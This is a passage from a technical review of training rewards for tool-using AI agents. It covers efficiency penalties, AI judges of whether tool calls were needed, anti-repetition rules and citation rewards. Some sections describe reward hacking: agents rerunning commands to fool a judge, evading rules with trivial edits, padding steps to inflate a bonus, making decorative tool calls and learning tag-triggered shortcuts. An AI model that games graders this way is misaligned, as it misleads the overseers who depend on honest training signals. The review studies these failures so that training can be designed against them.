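If the wrong answer counted as an efficiency reward of 0, the mean would fall from 0.57 to 0.43, and the advantage of the one-call rollout would change from −0.20 to +0.20. The more wrong answers a group contained, the more efficient every right answer would seem. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a related problem with length penalties, where wrong answers make right ones seem too long. If half the group is right and the right answers average 400 tokens, the wrong ones count as zeros and lower the benchmark to 200. A right answer of 300 tokens then counts as too long, although it is shorter than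 the average right answer.

HDPO compares tool use only among correct answers, so it gives no efficiency signal when fewer than two answers are right. The agent therefore learns mainly to answer correctly early in training, and the pressure to make fewer tool calls grows as it improves. Yan and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

HDPO can still discourage a right answer. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, the size used in its experiments, 15 are right and only one of those used a tool, once. That rollout has an accuracy advantage of +0.26 and a weighted efficiency advantage of −0.56, for a total of −0.30. The wrong answer gets −3.87. With these weights and uniform format scores, a right answer always gets a higher total advantage than a wrong one in the same group, because their accuracy advantages differ by at least 2 and the efficiency term can subtract at most 0.56.

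### Does a small added penalty disappear?

The argument against small penalties holds for groups with both right and wrong answers. In the group above, suppose the wrong rollout made two calls and the designer subtracts 0.01 per call. The advantages of the right answers are then +0.62, +0.59 and +0.52, so four extra calls lower the advantage by only 0.09, compared with 0.36 under HDPO. However, the designer could match HDPO's difference in this group by raising the penalty to 0.04 per call, which would still keep every right answer far above the wrong one.

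The argument fails when every answer in the group is right. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the accuracy reward, which is then zero. The penalty alone then determines the advantages, just as a tiny bonus would. Suppose four right answers took 0, 1, 3 and 4 calls, and each call costs c. The mean reward is 1 − 2c and the standard deviation is 1.58c, so c cancels:

| Calls | Reward | Advantage |
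|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.26 |
| 1 | 1 − c | +0.63 |
| 3 | 1 − 3c | −0.63 |
| 4 | 1 − 4c | −1.26 |

The advantages are the same whether c is 0.1 or 0.001. From first to last they span 2.53, compared with 0.38 under HDPO with its weight of 0.15. So even a small added penalty has a very strong effect on questions that the agent always gets right, though it has little effect on questions that the agent sometimes gets wrong. HDPO's benefit is that it makes the pressure more even across questions, which means weaker pressure on the easiest ones.

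Li and colleagues proved more generally that an added length term can still affect the advantages when the task reward barely varies within the group. Their experiments also suggest that the size of the coefficient can matter little. They compared ordinary GRPO with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct responses and depends on their length relative to other correct responses. They tested coefficients of 0.01 and 0.2 on AIME 2024 and the easier MATH500.

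| Training | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Coefficient 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Coefficient 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

On MATH500, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 shortened responses by more than three quarters and lowered the score by 11 points. Making the coefficient 20 times larger shortened responses by only another 6 percent but lowered the score much further. On the harder AIME problems, the penalty shortened responses less and barely changed the score. This is roughly what one would expect if easy questions often produce groups in which every answer is correct.

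One remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette compare each response with the average of the others and don't scale the difference, so a small coefficient stays small. Their 7-billion-parameter model used 30 percent fewer tokens on MATH problems and lost about 1 percent in accuracy. But leaving out the division can cause other problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, left it out when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make correct tool calls in a required format. The model never learned the format in five runs, whereas with ordinary GRPO it produced the correct format 76 percent of the time.

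### What Metis gained

Yan and colleagues report that HDPO reduced tool use to 2 percent, compared with 98 percent for ordinary GRPO. They give these figures as an example, and tool use may have been higher on some tasks. They credit code execution for part of Metis's 26.4-point gain over the untrained model on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. That contribution would be hard to explain if Metis used tools on only 2 percent of those problems.

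They also compared accuracy at several weights for the efficiency signal, training every model on the same data. A weight of zero gives ordinary GRPO. V* Bench and HRBench test perception of fine detail in images, CharXiv tests reasoning about charts, and MathVista tests visual mathematics.

| Training | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
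| GRPO, weight 0 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

At a weight of 0.15, HDPO beat ordinary GRPO on all five benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.1 points. Raising the weight to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five, though it stayed above ordinary GRPO on four. Yan and colleagues think that the higher weight discouraged calls the agent needed, and that 0.10 was too weak to stop unnecessary ones. The comparison reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether tool use changed as they suggest. It also gives one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so 0.15 could have scored best partly by luck.

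More importantly, the experiment doesn't test adding the penalty to the accuracy reward. It shows that HDPO can improve on a reward for accuracy alone. The claim that keeping the two rewards separate works better than adding them rests on the derivation, which doesn't hold for groups in which every answer is correct.

Liu and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing that claim, although they concern response length. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, but it compares each reward across the whole group, including wrong answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tested combined and separate advantages, each with and without a gate that allowed the length reward only for correct answers. The last column is the average over AIME and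 four other problem sets.

| Advantages | Gate | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | No | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| Separate | No | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Combined | Yes | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Separate | Yes | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4 percent on AIME and exceeded the limit 85.6 percent of the time. Only combining a gate with separate advantages improved on that accuracy. The gate alone mainly allowed longer responses, and separate advantages alone raised average accuracy by less than a point. This supports HDPO's use of both, but AIME has so few problems that the exact gaps are uncertain.

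Without a gate, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that staying within the limit is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns to do so first, even at a lower weight. In one training run, a smaller model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell. With the gate, changing the weight had a more predictable effect.

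The training data may explain part of the fall in Metis's tool use, because the model had already seen much more selective tool use before reinforcement learning with HDPO began. Yan and colleagues first trained it on worked examples, many of them from earlier agents that used tools by default. They removed examples that the untrained model solved without tools in all eight tries, and examples with code that failed to run. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then removed examples of poor reasoning or pointless tool use, such as rotating an image that was already clear. The researchers also added examples that used no tools.

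For reinforcement learning, they kept about 5,000 questions that the model got right in some but not all of eight tries. This removed many of the easy questions on which an added penalty would have been strongest, so their argument about small penalties fits their own data better than unfiltered data. As the agent improved, however, groups of attempts in which every answer was correct would have become more common.

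The prompt also discourages tool use, with instructions to minimize unnecessary calls, not to use tools to confirm what the agent already knows, and to verify an answer only when the agent is unsure of a critical detail. The models in the accuracy comparison shared the same data, so the filtering alone can't explain HDPO's accuracy gains over ordinary GRPO. But without tool-use figures for the same models, it is unclear how much of the fall from 98 to 2 percent came from HDPO alone.

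## How well does an AI judge of necessity work during training?

To penalize unnecessary tool calls, developers must decide whether each call was necessary, and they often leave that decision to an AI judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this approach in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained an agent into a habit of needless searching and then used a judge to prevent it.

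### A tag that triggers needless searches

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions, giving it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Half were factual questions from Natural Questions, where searching helps, and half were mathematics problems from DeepMath, where Python can help. They added a tag to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. One tag was the word REFERENCE, another imitated an entry in a web index, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. They ran GRPO training separately for each tag. The tags had no bearing on whether a question needed a search, but in the training data they appeared only on questions where searching helps.

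The researchers then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the tag. Some came from DeepMath and others from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Tag | Test | Search rate with tag | Search rate without tag | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 |
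| Answer markers | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 |

The tag caused extra searches only in agents trained with it. In agents trained on untagged questions, adding a tag changed the search rate by less than two points. An outcome reward would have done little to reduce the extra searches, because they barely lowered accuracy. The agent solved 83.0 percent of the GSM8K problems with the web-index tag, when it searched often, and 84.4 percent without the tag, when it almost never searched.

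In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached tags that suggest code, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems. These tags raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and agents trained without tags showed nearly the same changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well the agent had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45 and 50 percent. They think an agent links a cue to a tool only once it can use the tool well, so more capable agents may be more prone to such shortcuts.

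The tag's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached the code tags to the factual questions instead, needless searches on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. Search tags on the mathematics problems had no clear effect on Python calls. Only one of the four pairings of tag and task produced a large effect, so the explanation based on skill is plausible but not well tested. The well-learned task also used web search while the poorly learned one used Python, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of the tool. Training an agent until it improved at mathematics would be a better test.

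The effect also depended on the share of tagged training questions that were factual. When that share was at least 80 percent, the answer-marker tag raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points or more. At 70 percent or below, it raised them by at most 2.1 points. Each setting had only one run, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the effect without a judge by adding tagged training questions that don't need a search.

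### The judge and its penalty

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested a judge, GPT-5 Nano, that rates every tool call. It receives the question, the type of tool and the text the agent sent to the tool, but not the earlier calls, their results or the agent's reasoning.

Under the judge's prompt, a tool call is unnecessary if a competent model could get the right answer without it. Calls for trivial arithmetic, formatting and double-checking count as unnecessary. The judge must consider what the question requires, not whether the tool input looks reasonable, so a well-written query doesn't justify a web search for an arithmetic problem.

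The reward is

correctness (1 or 0) − 0.5 × number of calls marked unnecessary

Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the agent to make extra calls that the judge was likely to approve. Srinivasan's simulated agent repeated suitable calls to earn such a bonus.

The next table gives the results on tagged mathematics problems. "No tags" means that the agent trained on untagged questions.

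| Tag | Test | Search rate, no penalty | Search rate, penalty | Accuracy, no tags | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 0.0% | 59.0% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 23.4% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.3% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
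| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5% | 0.2% | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3% | 0.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the needless searches, and accuracy rose in all six comparisons with the unpenalized agent. The penalized agent was also more accurate than the agent trained without tags in five of the six. On DeepMath it scored lower, at 55.2 percent compared with 59.0, but the difference could be due to chance.

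### Did the needed searches survive?

All the results with the penalty are for mathematics, where the agent never needs to search. An agent that had stopped searching altogether could have produced the same search rates, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty preserved useful searches.

Such a loss would show up on factual questions. Without the penalty, training on untagged questions raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 25.4 to 55.2 percent, presumably largely through searching. Yang and colleagues don't report the penalized agent's accuracy or search rate on these questions. They also don't report how often it used Python on mathematics, although the penalty applies to those calls too.

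The experiment also doesn't compare the judge with a simpler penalty. Deducting 0.5 for every search might have removed the needless searches equally well, though it might also have hurt performance more on factual questions. Because the researchers knew which questions were mathematics, a simple rule could have penalized web searches on those questions alone. A judge would be more useful on mixed data without subject labels, but the experiment doesn't test that.

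Each run used one random seed and lasted 30 steps. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall to nearly zero with all three tags, but 30 steps may be too few to show whether an agent would eventually learn to get around the judge.

The judge's prompt counts a call as necessary if the question requires the tool "at some point", and the judge can't see the earlier calls. If a factual question takes one search, the judge has no basis for marking a fifth identical search as unnecessary. The penalty can therefore discourage an agent from using the wrong tool, but not from repeating a call.

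The competent-model test also doesn't account for the agent's own knowledge. A judge that followed the prompt perfectly would penalize the agent for looking up a fact that only a larger model could recall, and for double-checking anything.

The deduction is also large. Two calls marked unnecessary reduce the reward for a correct answer to 0, the same as for a wrong answer with no calls, and a third reduces it to −0.5. Additive rewards already have this weakness, and the possibility that the judge is wrong makes it worse.

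### What judge errors cost

Suppose the judge wrongly flags a needed call with probability e and correctly flags a needless one with probability d. If each flag costs α, the expected costs are

needed call: α × e

needless call: α × d

With the deduction of 0.5 that Yang and colleagues used, the costs are:

| Judge | Needed calls flagged | Needless calls flagged | Cost of a needed call | Cost of a needless call |
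|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Good | 5% | 80% | 0.025 | 0.40 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the mediocre judge, a needed call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. An agent that makes four needed searches loses 0.4 in reward on average and has an 18 percent chance of getting at least two flags, which would cancel the reward for a correct answer.

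On average, the penalty is therefore αe for every call, plus an extra α(d − e) for each needless one. Only the extra penalty depends on how well the judge tells needless calls from necessary ones. If it flags both equally often, a flat penalty on every call would have the same average effect without the expense of running a judge.

Yang and colleagues tested only a deduction of 0.5, but a smaller one would reduce the harm from the judge's errors. The insurance calls in Srinivasan's simulation each added less than 0.04 correct answers, so a deduction of 0.05 would deter them if the judge flagged 80 percent of them. If the judge also wrongly flagged 20 percent of needed calls, the deduction would reduce the reward for a needed call by only 0.01 on average.

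These averages assume that errors occur at random, but a judge may consistently misjudge certain kinds of question. Suppose a search raises accuracy from 60 to 95 percent, a gain of 0.35, and each flagged search carries a penalty of 0.5. If the judge flags 20 percent of needed searches at random, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the agent should keep searching. If it instead flags every search on one fifth of the questions, its average error rate is the same, but the penalty on those questions exceeds the gain and the agent does better not to search. Its accuracy then falls by 35 points on those questions and by 7 points overall.

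The share of mistaken flags also grows as training succeeds. When 10 percent of an agent's calls are needless, about 36 percent of the flags from the good judge in the table are mistakes. Once the agent has reduced needless calls to 2 percent, 75 percent of the flags are mistakes, because almost all the remaining calls are needed. Reducing the penalty as training progresses may therefore help.

Under GRPO, the judge's errors may also teach the agent to word its queries in ways that pass the judge. Suppose all eight rollouts of a question search once and answer correctly, but the judge wrongly flags one search as unnecessary. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The comparison favors the queries that the judge accepted. It can't favor answering without a search, because every rollout searched.

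### How accurately do judges rate individual steps?

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 AI judges with human experts. The experts labeled 8,509 steps from agents' work as effective, neutral or harmful. Neutral steps included redundant restatements and harmless exploration. Two experts working independently agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the final labels 81.6 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 matched them 70.1 percent.

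These figures look less impressive given that a judge could match roughly 63 percent of the labels by calling every step effective. They are also weak evidence of how well a judge detects redundancy, because only about 5 percent of the steps were neutral, and a judge could miss all of them and still score about 95 percent.

The two judges that Fan and colleagues analyzed in detail did worst on neutral steps, often rating them as effective. In training, this error would weaken the penalty by leaving needless calls unpenalized, though it is less damaging than flagging needed calls. Whether a step was useful often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses or ignores a document it found. A judge that rates each call as it happens lacks that evidence.

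Newer models have not closed the gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested the GPT-5.6 family on agents that operate a desktop computer. The judges received a whole attempt, often with hundreds of screenshots, and labeled each step. The strongest identified which part of the task a step was aimed at nearly as well as people did, scoring 97.0 against 98.4. On whether the step made progress, the question closest to necessity, it scored 74.7 against 94.1 for people. The cheapest model scored 52.8. (The scores average F1 over the possible labels, so they are not percentages of correct verdicts.)

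Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous cases rather than errors by the judge. If an agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, people can reasonably disagree about whether that step was progress.

Larger judges don't necessarily do better on hard cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) compared six judges' ratings of tool calls with scores computed from reference solutions. On difficult requests, when the judges could not see the reference, all six reached 77 to 82 percent agreement, regardless of size. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so this doesn't mean they were wrong about a fifth of the calls. Having the judge reason first added at most 0.3 points. Detailed scoring instructions added up to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, but they helped another pairing less overall and made it worse on hard requests.

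An AI judge can mistake necessary repetition for waste. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a household robot sets a table by picking up one plate and putting it down, then doing the same with a second plate. The judge marked the second round as redundant. Judges also missed waste when a robot picked up an object long before using it. A judge that compares whole attempts can have the opposite bias. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that prefer the longer attempt even when the extra steps add nothing, and tests for this by adding redundant repeated steps.

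### What the judge needs to see

How much information the judge receives can matter more than its size. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure. A program then introduced single faults into the agent's work, which gave every attempt an exact label without human annotators.

A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 faultless attempts, with rates from 0 to 76 percent depending on the kind of case. When the same judge could see every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged none of the faultless attempts and caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions caught 99 percent of all faults but also flagged every faultless attempt. Its flags therefore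 didn't separate faulty attempts from faultless ones, and during training it would have acted as a flat penalty on nearly every attempt.

To detect this problem, Mohammadi recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the original, faultless attempts from its flag rate on the faulty versions. For calls, this difference is the d − e that determines how much a judge adds to a flat penalty. But the test desk is much simpler than most real work, and even with no false alarms in 100 attempts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent.

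A judge that sees every step still can't tell what the agent knows. Agents themselves estimate this poorly, and an outside judge has even less information. When Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help with a question, the answers matched their measured need only loosely. GPT-5.5 sometimes said it needed help when it didn't, and sometimes said it didn't when it did.

A training method can test whether a search was necessary instead of guessing. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each search query to the agent's own model as a question, without search. An AI judge then only has to decide whether the unaided answer matches what the agent concluded from its search. If it does, the method treats the search as unnecessary. It also checks steps without a search for factual or logical errors, which it counts as missed searches.

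A rollout with a correct answer and the correct format then earns a bonus proportional to its share of good steps. The share of searches that the check flagged as unnecessary fell to 2.3 percent, from over 27 percent for earlier agents. Average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter model was 67.2 percent. Unlike *Spurious Tool Use*, *HiPRAG* also reports missed searches. The rate of missed searches fell too, but at best 29.0 percent of the steps without a search contained errors. Both measurements use the same checks as the training reward, so they would not reveal whether an agent had learned to satisfy the checks without searching more sensibly.

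### Rules that protect a judge

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge for longer tasks, such as fixing software bugs and working on a command line. The agent first writes a plan. A language model translates the plan into stages in the formal language Lean, each with conditions that must hold at the end. Code checks the conditions it can, and the AI judge decides the rest.

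An agent can mislead the AI judge. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix a bug and test the result, the agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything, which looks like persistent work.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues check every step with six rules. A rule flags a step if the agent:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- repeats a command within a stage without changing anything in between
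- runs a command that does nothing or only waits
- prints fixed text
- runs a script that only prints fixed text
- takes no action, unless it is the final step.

The rules can only lower the reward, so the agent can't collect points by satisfying them repeatedly. A solved task counts as 1 and an unsolved one as −1. Passing a stage adds 0.5 if the task is solved and 0.2 if it isn't, and failing a stage subtracts the same amount. If a rule flags a step, that step's reward can be at most −1.

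| Task | Stage, according to the checks | Reward for a step | Reward if a rule flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Solved | Failed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Unsolved | Passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Unsolved | Failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Unlike the penalty in *Spurious Tool Use*, a flag affects only the flagged step, so the rest of a successful rollout keeps its reward. The stage rewards and rules apply only when none of a task's rollouts succeed or at least 75 percent do. Otherwise, training uses only the outcome.

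In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the agent trained with the rules fixed 56.0 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after 30 training steps. Without the rules, it fixed 49.4 percent and made 18.7 percent more tool calls. Repeated commands also rose 66.8 percent above the untrained model's level, whereas with the rules they almost disappeared. This judge therefore needed protection, but the test didn't measure how well the rules would have worked without the judge.

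When no rollout solves a task, the formula penalizes fooling the judge less than failing honestly. If an agent fools the judge into passing a stage, its flagged steps receive −1 and its other steps −0.8, while every step of an honest failure receives −1.2. Wang and colleagues observed almost no gaming of the kinds their rules cover, but this difference could matter for tricks that the rules only partly catch.

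They also measured how often the stage verdicts were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 5,912 verdicts and disagreed with 4.84 percent. The researchers checked a sample of its reviews by hand and confirmed nearly all of them. The most common cause of error was missing context, because the judge received the record in pieces of at most 16,384 tokens. On long tasks, the reason for a call may lie outside the piece the judge is reading.

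### Judges and rules compared

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but judges can be expensive because training produces so many rollouts. In the *OSWorld-Pro* tests, judging 305 tasks cost about $250 ($0.82 per task) with the strongest model and $15 ($0.05 per task) with the cheapest. The main training run for the 9-billion-parameter *Lean4AgenticRL* agent produced about 164,000 rollouts. At those prices, judging each rollout once would cost about $134,000 with the strongest model or $8,300 with the cheapest. Judging text without screenshots should cost less. However, the cheapest judge was also the worst at recognizing progress.

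Using the judge before training can save money. Ye and colleagues did this to set their call budgets, and they used a second prompt to check each estimate. An error in a budget makes the penalty too strong or too weak for that task, but the agent still earns more reward for making fewer calls. If the judge instead rates individual calls, an error can penalize a call that the agent needed.

Rules can detect fewer kinds of unnecessary calls than AI judges can. They can detect an identical command, but not a reworded search for the same fact or a first search that the agent didn't need. Still, simple repetition can account for much of the waste. Ye and colleagues' training removed calls from the 9-billion-parameter agent at low effort, and their judge classed 58 percent of the removed calls as repeats of earlier ones.

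In Mohammadi's support desk, eight rules about matters such as refund amounts and customer identity did not cover one type of fault, in which the agent looked up an order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The rules caught none of the 50 cases. The 14-billion-parameter judge caught all of them, though it may have noticed the missing policy check and not the redundant lookup. A ninth rule that required a fixed sequence of calls also caught all 50, but it flagged 27 of 47 acceptable attempts by a real agent because they had taken other valid routes. A narrower rule against repeating a lookup when nothing has changed would probably have caught the fault with fewer false alarms.

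Narrow rules also produce errors. An agent may have good reason to wait for a server to start, or to check three times whether a long job has finished, but the rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* would flag both.

An agent can game both a rule against repetition and an AI judge. It can evade the rule by making a trivial edit between two test runs. This gains it nothing directly, since an unflagged step earns no bonus, but the repeated tests may still lead the judge to rate its work more highly. A judge could recognize the edit as trivial, but it can also accept a plausible-looking routine that achieves nothing. An agent can also inflate the bonus in *HiPRAG*, which depends on the share of good steps. An agent with one needless search in two steps gets half the bonus. If it adds eight steps that state obvious facts, it gets 90 percent despite the same needless search.

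## Can training check that the agent used what a tool returned?

An agent can need a call and then ignore its result. In the perfume example, this would have happened if the model had found the passage that names McComb and still answered Houston. An agent can also use a result that it didn't need. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked 14 models which animal first orbited the Earth, and all of them answered Laika without a tool. After reading search results that the researchers had altered, several answered Albert II instead.

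A necessity penalty would discourage the search about Laika but not the search for the birthplace, whose result the agent ignored. To discourage ignoring results, training needs a way to check whether a tool's result affected what the agent did next.

### Decorative calls

Decorative tool calls, whose results the agent doesn't use, are easiest to spot in agents that answer questions about images. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two such agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large pictures. The agents can crop a picture to look more closely, and GPT-4o checked whether any of the crops showed the object. At least one crop did for 57 percent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's. For the rest, the agents cropped the wrong region but still answered correctly. Hou and colleagues suggest that models can often guess from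 cues such as the answer options.

These figures probably overstate how often cropping helped, because an agent may also ignore a crop that shows the object. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, cite experiments in which corrupting or removing the crops barely changed image agents' answers. They attribute this to a common bonus for any tool call in a rollout with a correct answer. The agent gets this bonus even if it crops empty sky instead of the right object.

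Both groups instead reward useful results. A judge model sees the question and the crop, but not the agent's reasoning, and decides whether the crop helps. In *FaithEyes*, the agent's own model does the judging, and the reward for tool use is

1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) ÷ all calls

Because this part of the reward is a ratio, a second helpful crop earns nothing extra. The agent also reads the verdict before it continues. On one benchmark of very large images, 53.1 percent of the correct answers that involved crops included a helpful crop. Without the ratio in the reward, that share fell to 9.8 percent, while average accuracy on perception tasks fell only from 79.4 to 78.1 percent.

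However, the judge checks only what the tool returned, so an agent could produce a helpful crop, ignore it, and guess the answer.

### Tool-call hacking in search agents

*Proof-of-Use* addresses tool-call hacking, the same problem in agents that search for text, and describes two symptoms.

An agent can settle on very few of its tools during training. Researchers trained DeepResearcher+, a version of the earlier search agent DeepResearcher, with a web search, a page browser and a knowledge graph (a database of facts about entities). It made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and 3.2 percent to the browser, so it rarely opened the pages it found. This is weak evidence that the agent ignored results, since the search snippets may often have contained the answer.

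The other symptom is that the agent's reasoning and answers stay the same when the results change. The researchers replaced a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found information, while their own agent said the result was unhelpful and tried another tool. This evidence is more direct, but they show only one example and give no rates. They had also trained their agent to make this kind of statement.

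The researchers consider search more exposed to this problem than code execution. A program's output often serves directly as the answer, and failures show up as errors or wrong numbers. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the agent's reasoning. If the agent already knew the fact, its rollout can look the same whether or not it read the passage. But code calls can also add nothing to the answer, as the empty code blocks in the *DeepEyesV2* experiment showed.

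### The rewards in *Proof-of-Use*

Every passage a tool returns has an identifier. After each call, the agent must say whether the result helped and cite the passages it used. Training combines several rewards.

The citation reward gives a step +1 if its format is valid, the cited passages exist and the citation fits the verdict. A "yes" verdict must cite at least one passage, and a "no" must cite none. Any other step gets −1. The rollout's reward is the average of these scores, or 0 if there were no tool calls.

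The swap test checks whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The software picks one step with a valid citation, alters the evidence and measures how the probability of a "yes" changes from q to q′.

| Agent's verdict | Alteration | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Replace the cited passages with text on unrelated topics | q − q′ |
| No | Replace one passage with invented text that looks relevant | q′ − q |

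If removing the cited evidence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.7. It receives no reward if it says "yes" regardless of what it reads.

For the final answer, an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores how well the cited passages support it, and a judge also compares it with the reference answer. The answer reward is

α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

The weight α depends on c, a running average of how often the agent has recently been right:

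α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

τ is the accuracy at which the two scores count equally, and κ sets how quickly the weight shifts. With τ at 0.5 and κ at 10, for example, α falls from 0.88 at 30 percent accuracy to 0.12 at 70 percent. Early in training, correct answers are rare, so the support score gives the agent more to learn from.

The total reward is the average of the citation, swap and answer rewards, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

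### What the method gained

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples from GPT-5, then trained it with these rewards. The fairest comparison is with DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers. On 2Wiki, an AI judge marked 78.0 percent of the new agent's answers correct, compared with 67.4 percent for DeepResearcher+. On HotpotQA, the figures were 67.2 and 61.7 percent. The new agent also led by 4.2 to 8.5 points on five question sets from outside its training data.

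Each of the two main tests used 512 questions. At that sample size, the 2Wiki gain is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but the HotpotQA gain is less certain. The worked examples may explain part of both gains by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point. They can't explain everything, since the model scored only 41.9 percent on 2Wiki after fine-tuning alone.

The researchers also tested the agents on biomedical questions with an irrelevant tool added. On BioASQ, the extra tool lowered the new agent's score by 1.7 points, from 45.6 to 43.9, and DeepResearcher's by 7.1 points, from 38.9 to 31.8. On a second biomedical set, the losses were 0.4 and 4.5 points. The new agent's smaller losses fit the purpose of the training, because an agent that detects unhelpful results should waste less effort on an irrelevant tool.

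None of these scores directly measures whether answers depend on evidence. Removing the support score made training unstable and often caused it to collapse, which shows that the score helped the agent learn. It may have helped simply by giving more frequent feedback.

### What the rewards pay for

The next table applies the reward formula to four rollouts late in training, with α at 0.12. It assumes that the used result scores 0.7 on the swap test and that the agent's verdict on an unhelpful result doesn't change.

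| Rollout | Citation | Swap test | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no call | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Right, one call declared unhelpful | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Right, one call used | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, one call declared unhelpful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An agent gets full citation credit for a step in which it correctly says that a result was unhelpful. This is sensible, because otherwise the agent would have a reason to claim that every result helped. But an answer without a call gets no citation credit, so an agent that already knows the answer more than doubles its reward by making a pointless search and dismissing the result. Even a wrong answer after a pointless search gets a higher reward than a right answer without one. Further calls add no citation credit, because the reward is an average, but they aren't penalized either.

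This works against a penalty for unnecessary calls. Suppose a developer subtracted 0.5 for each one, as in *Spurious Tool Use*. A needless search would then earn 0.13 if the agent dismissed the result, less than the 0.29 for answering directly. But it would still earn 0.40 if the agent used the result, so the agent would keep looking up facts it already knows.

The incentive may have done little harm in these experiments because most of the training questions require several facts that a small model is unlikely to know. The researchers also kept only worked examples with three to ten reasoning steps, so none showed a direct answer. The harm could be much larger on a mix of easy and hard questions.

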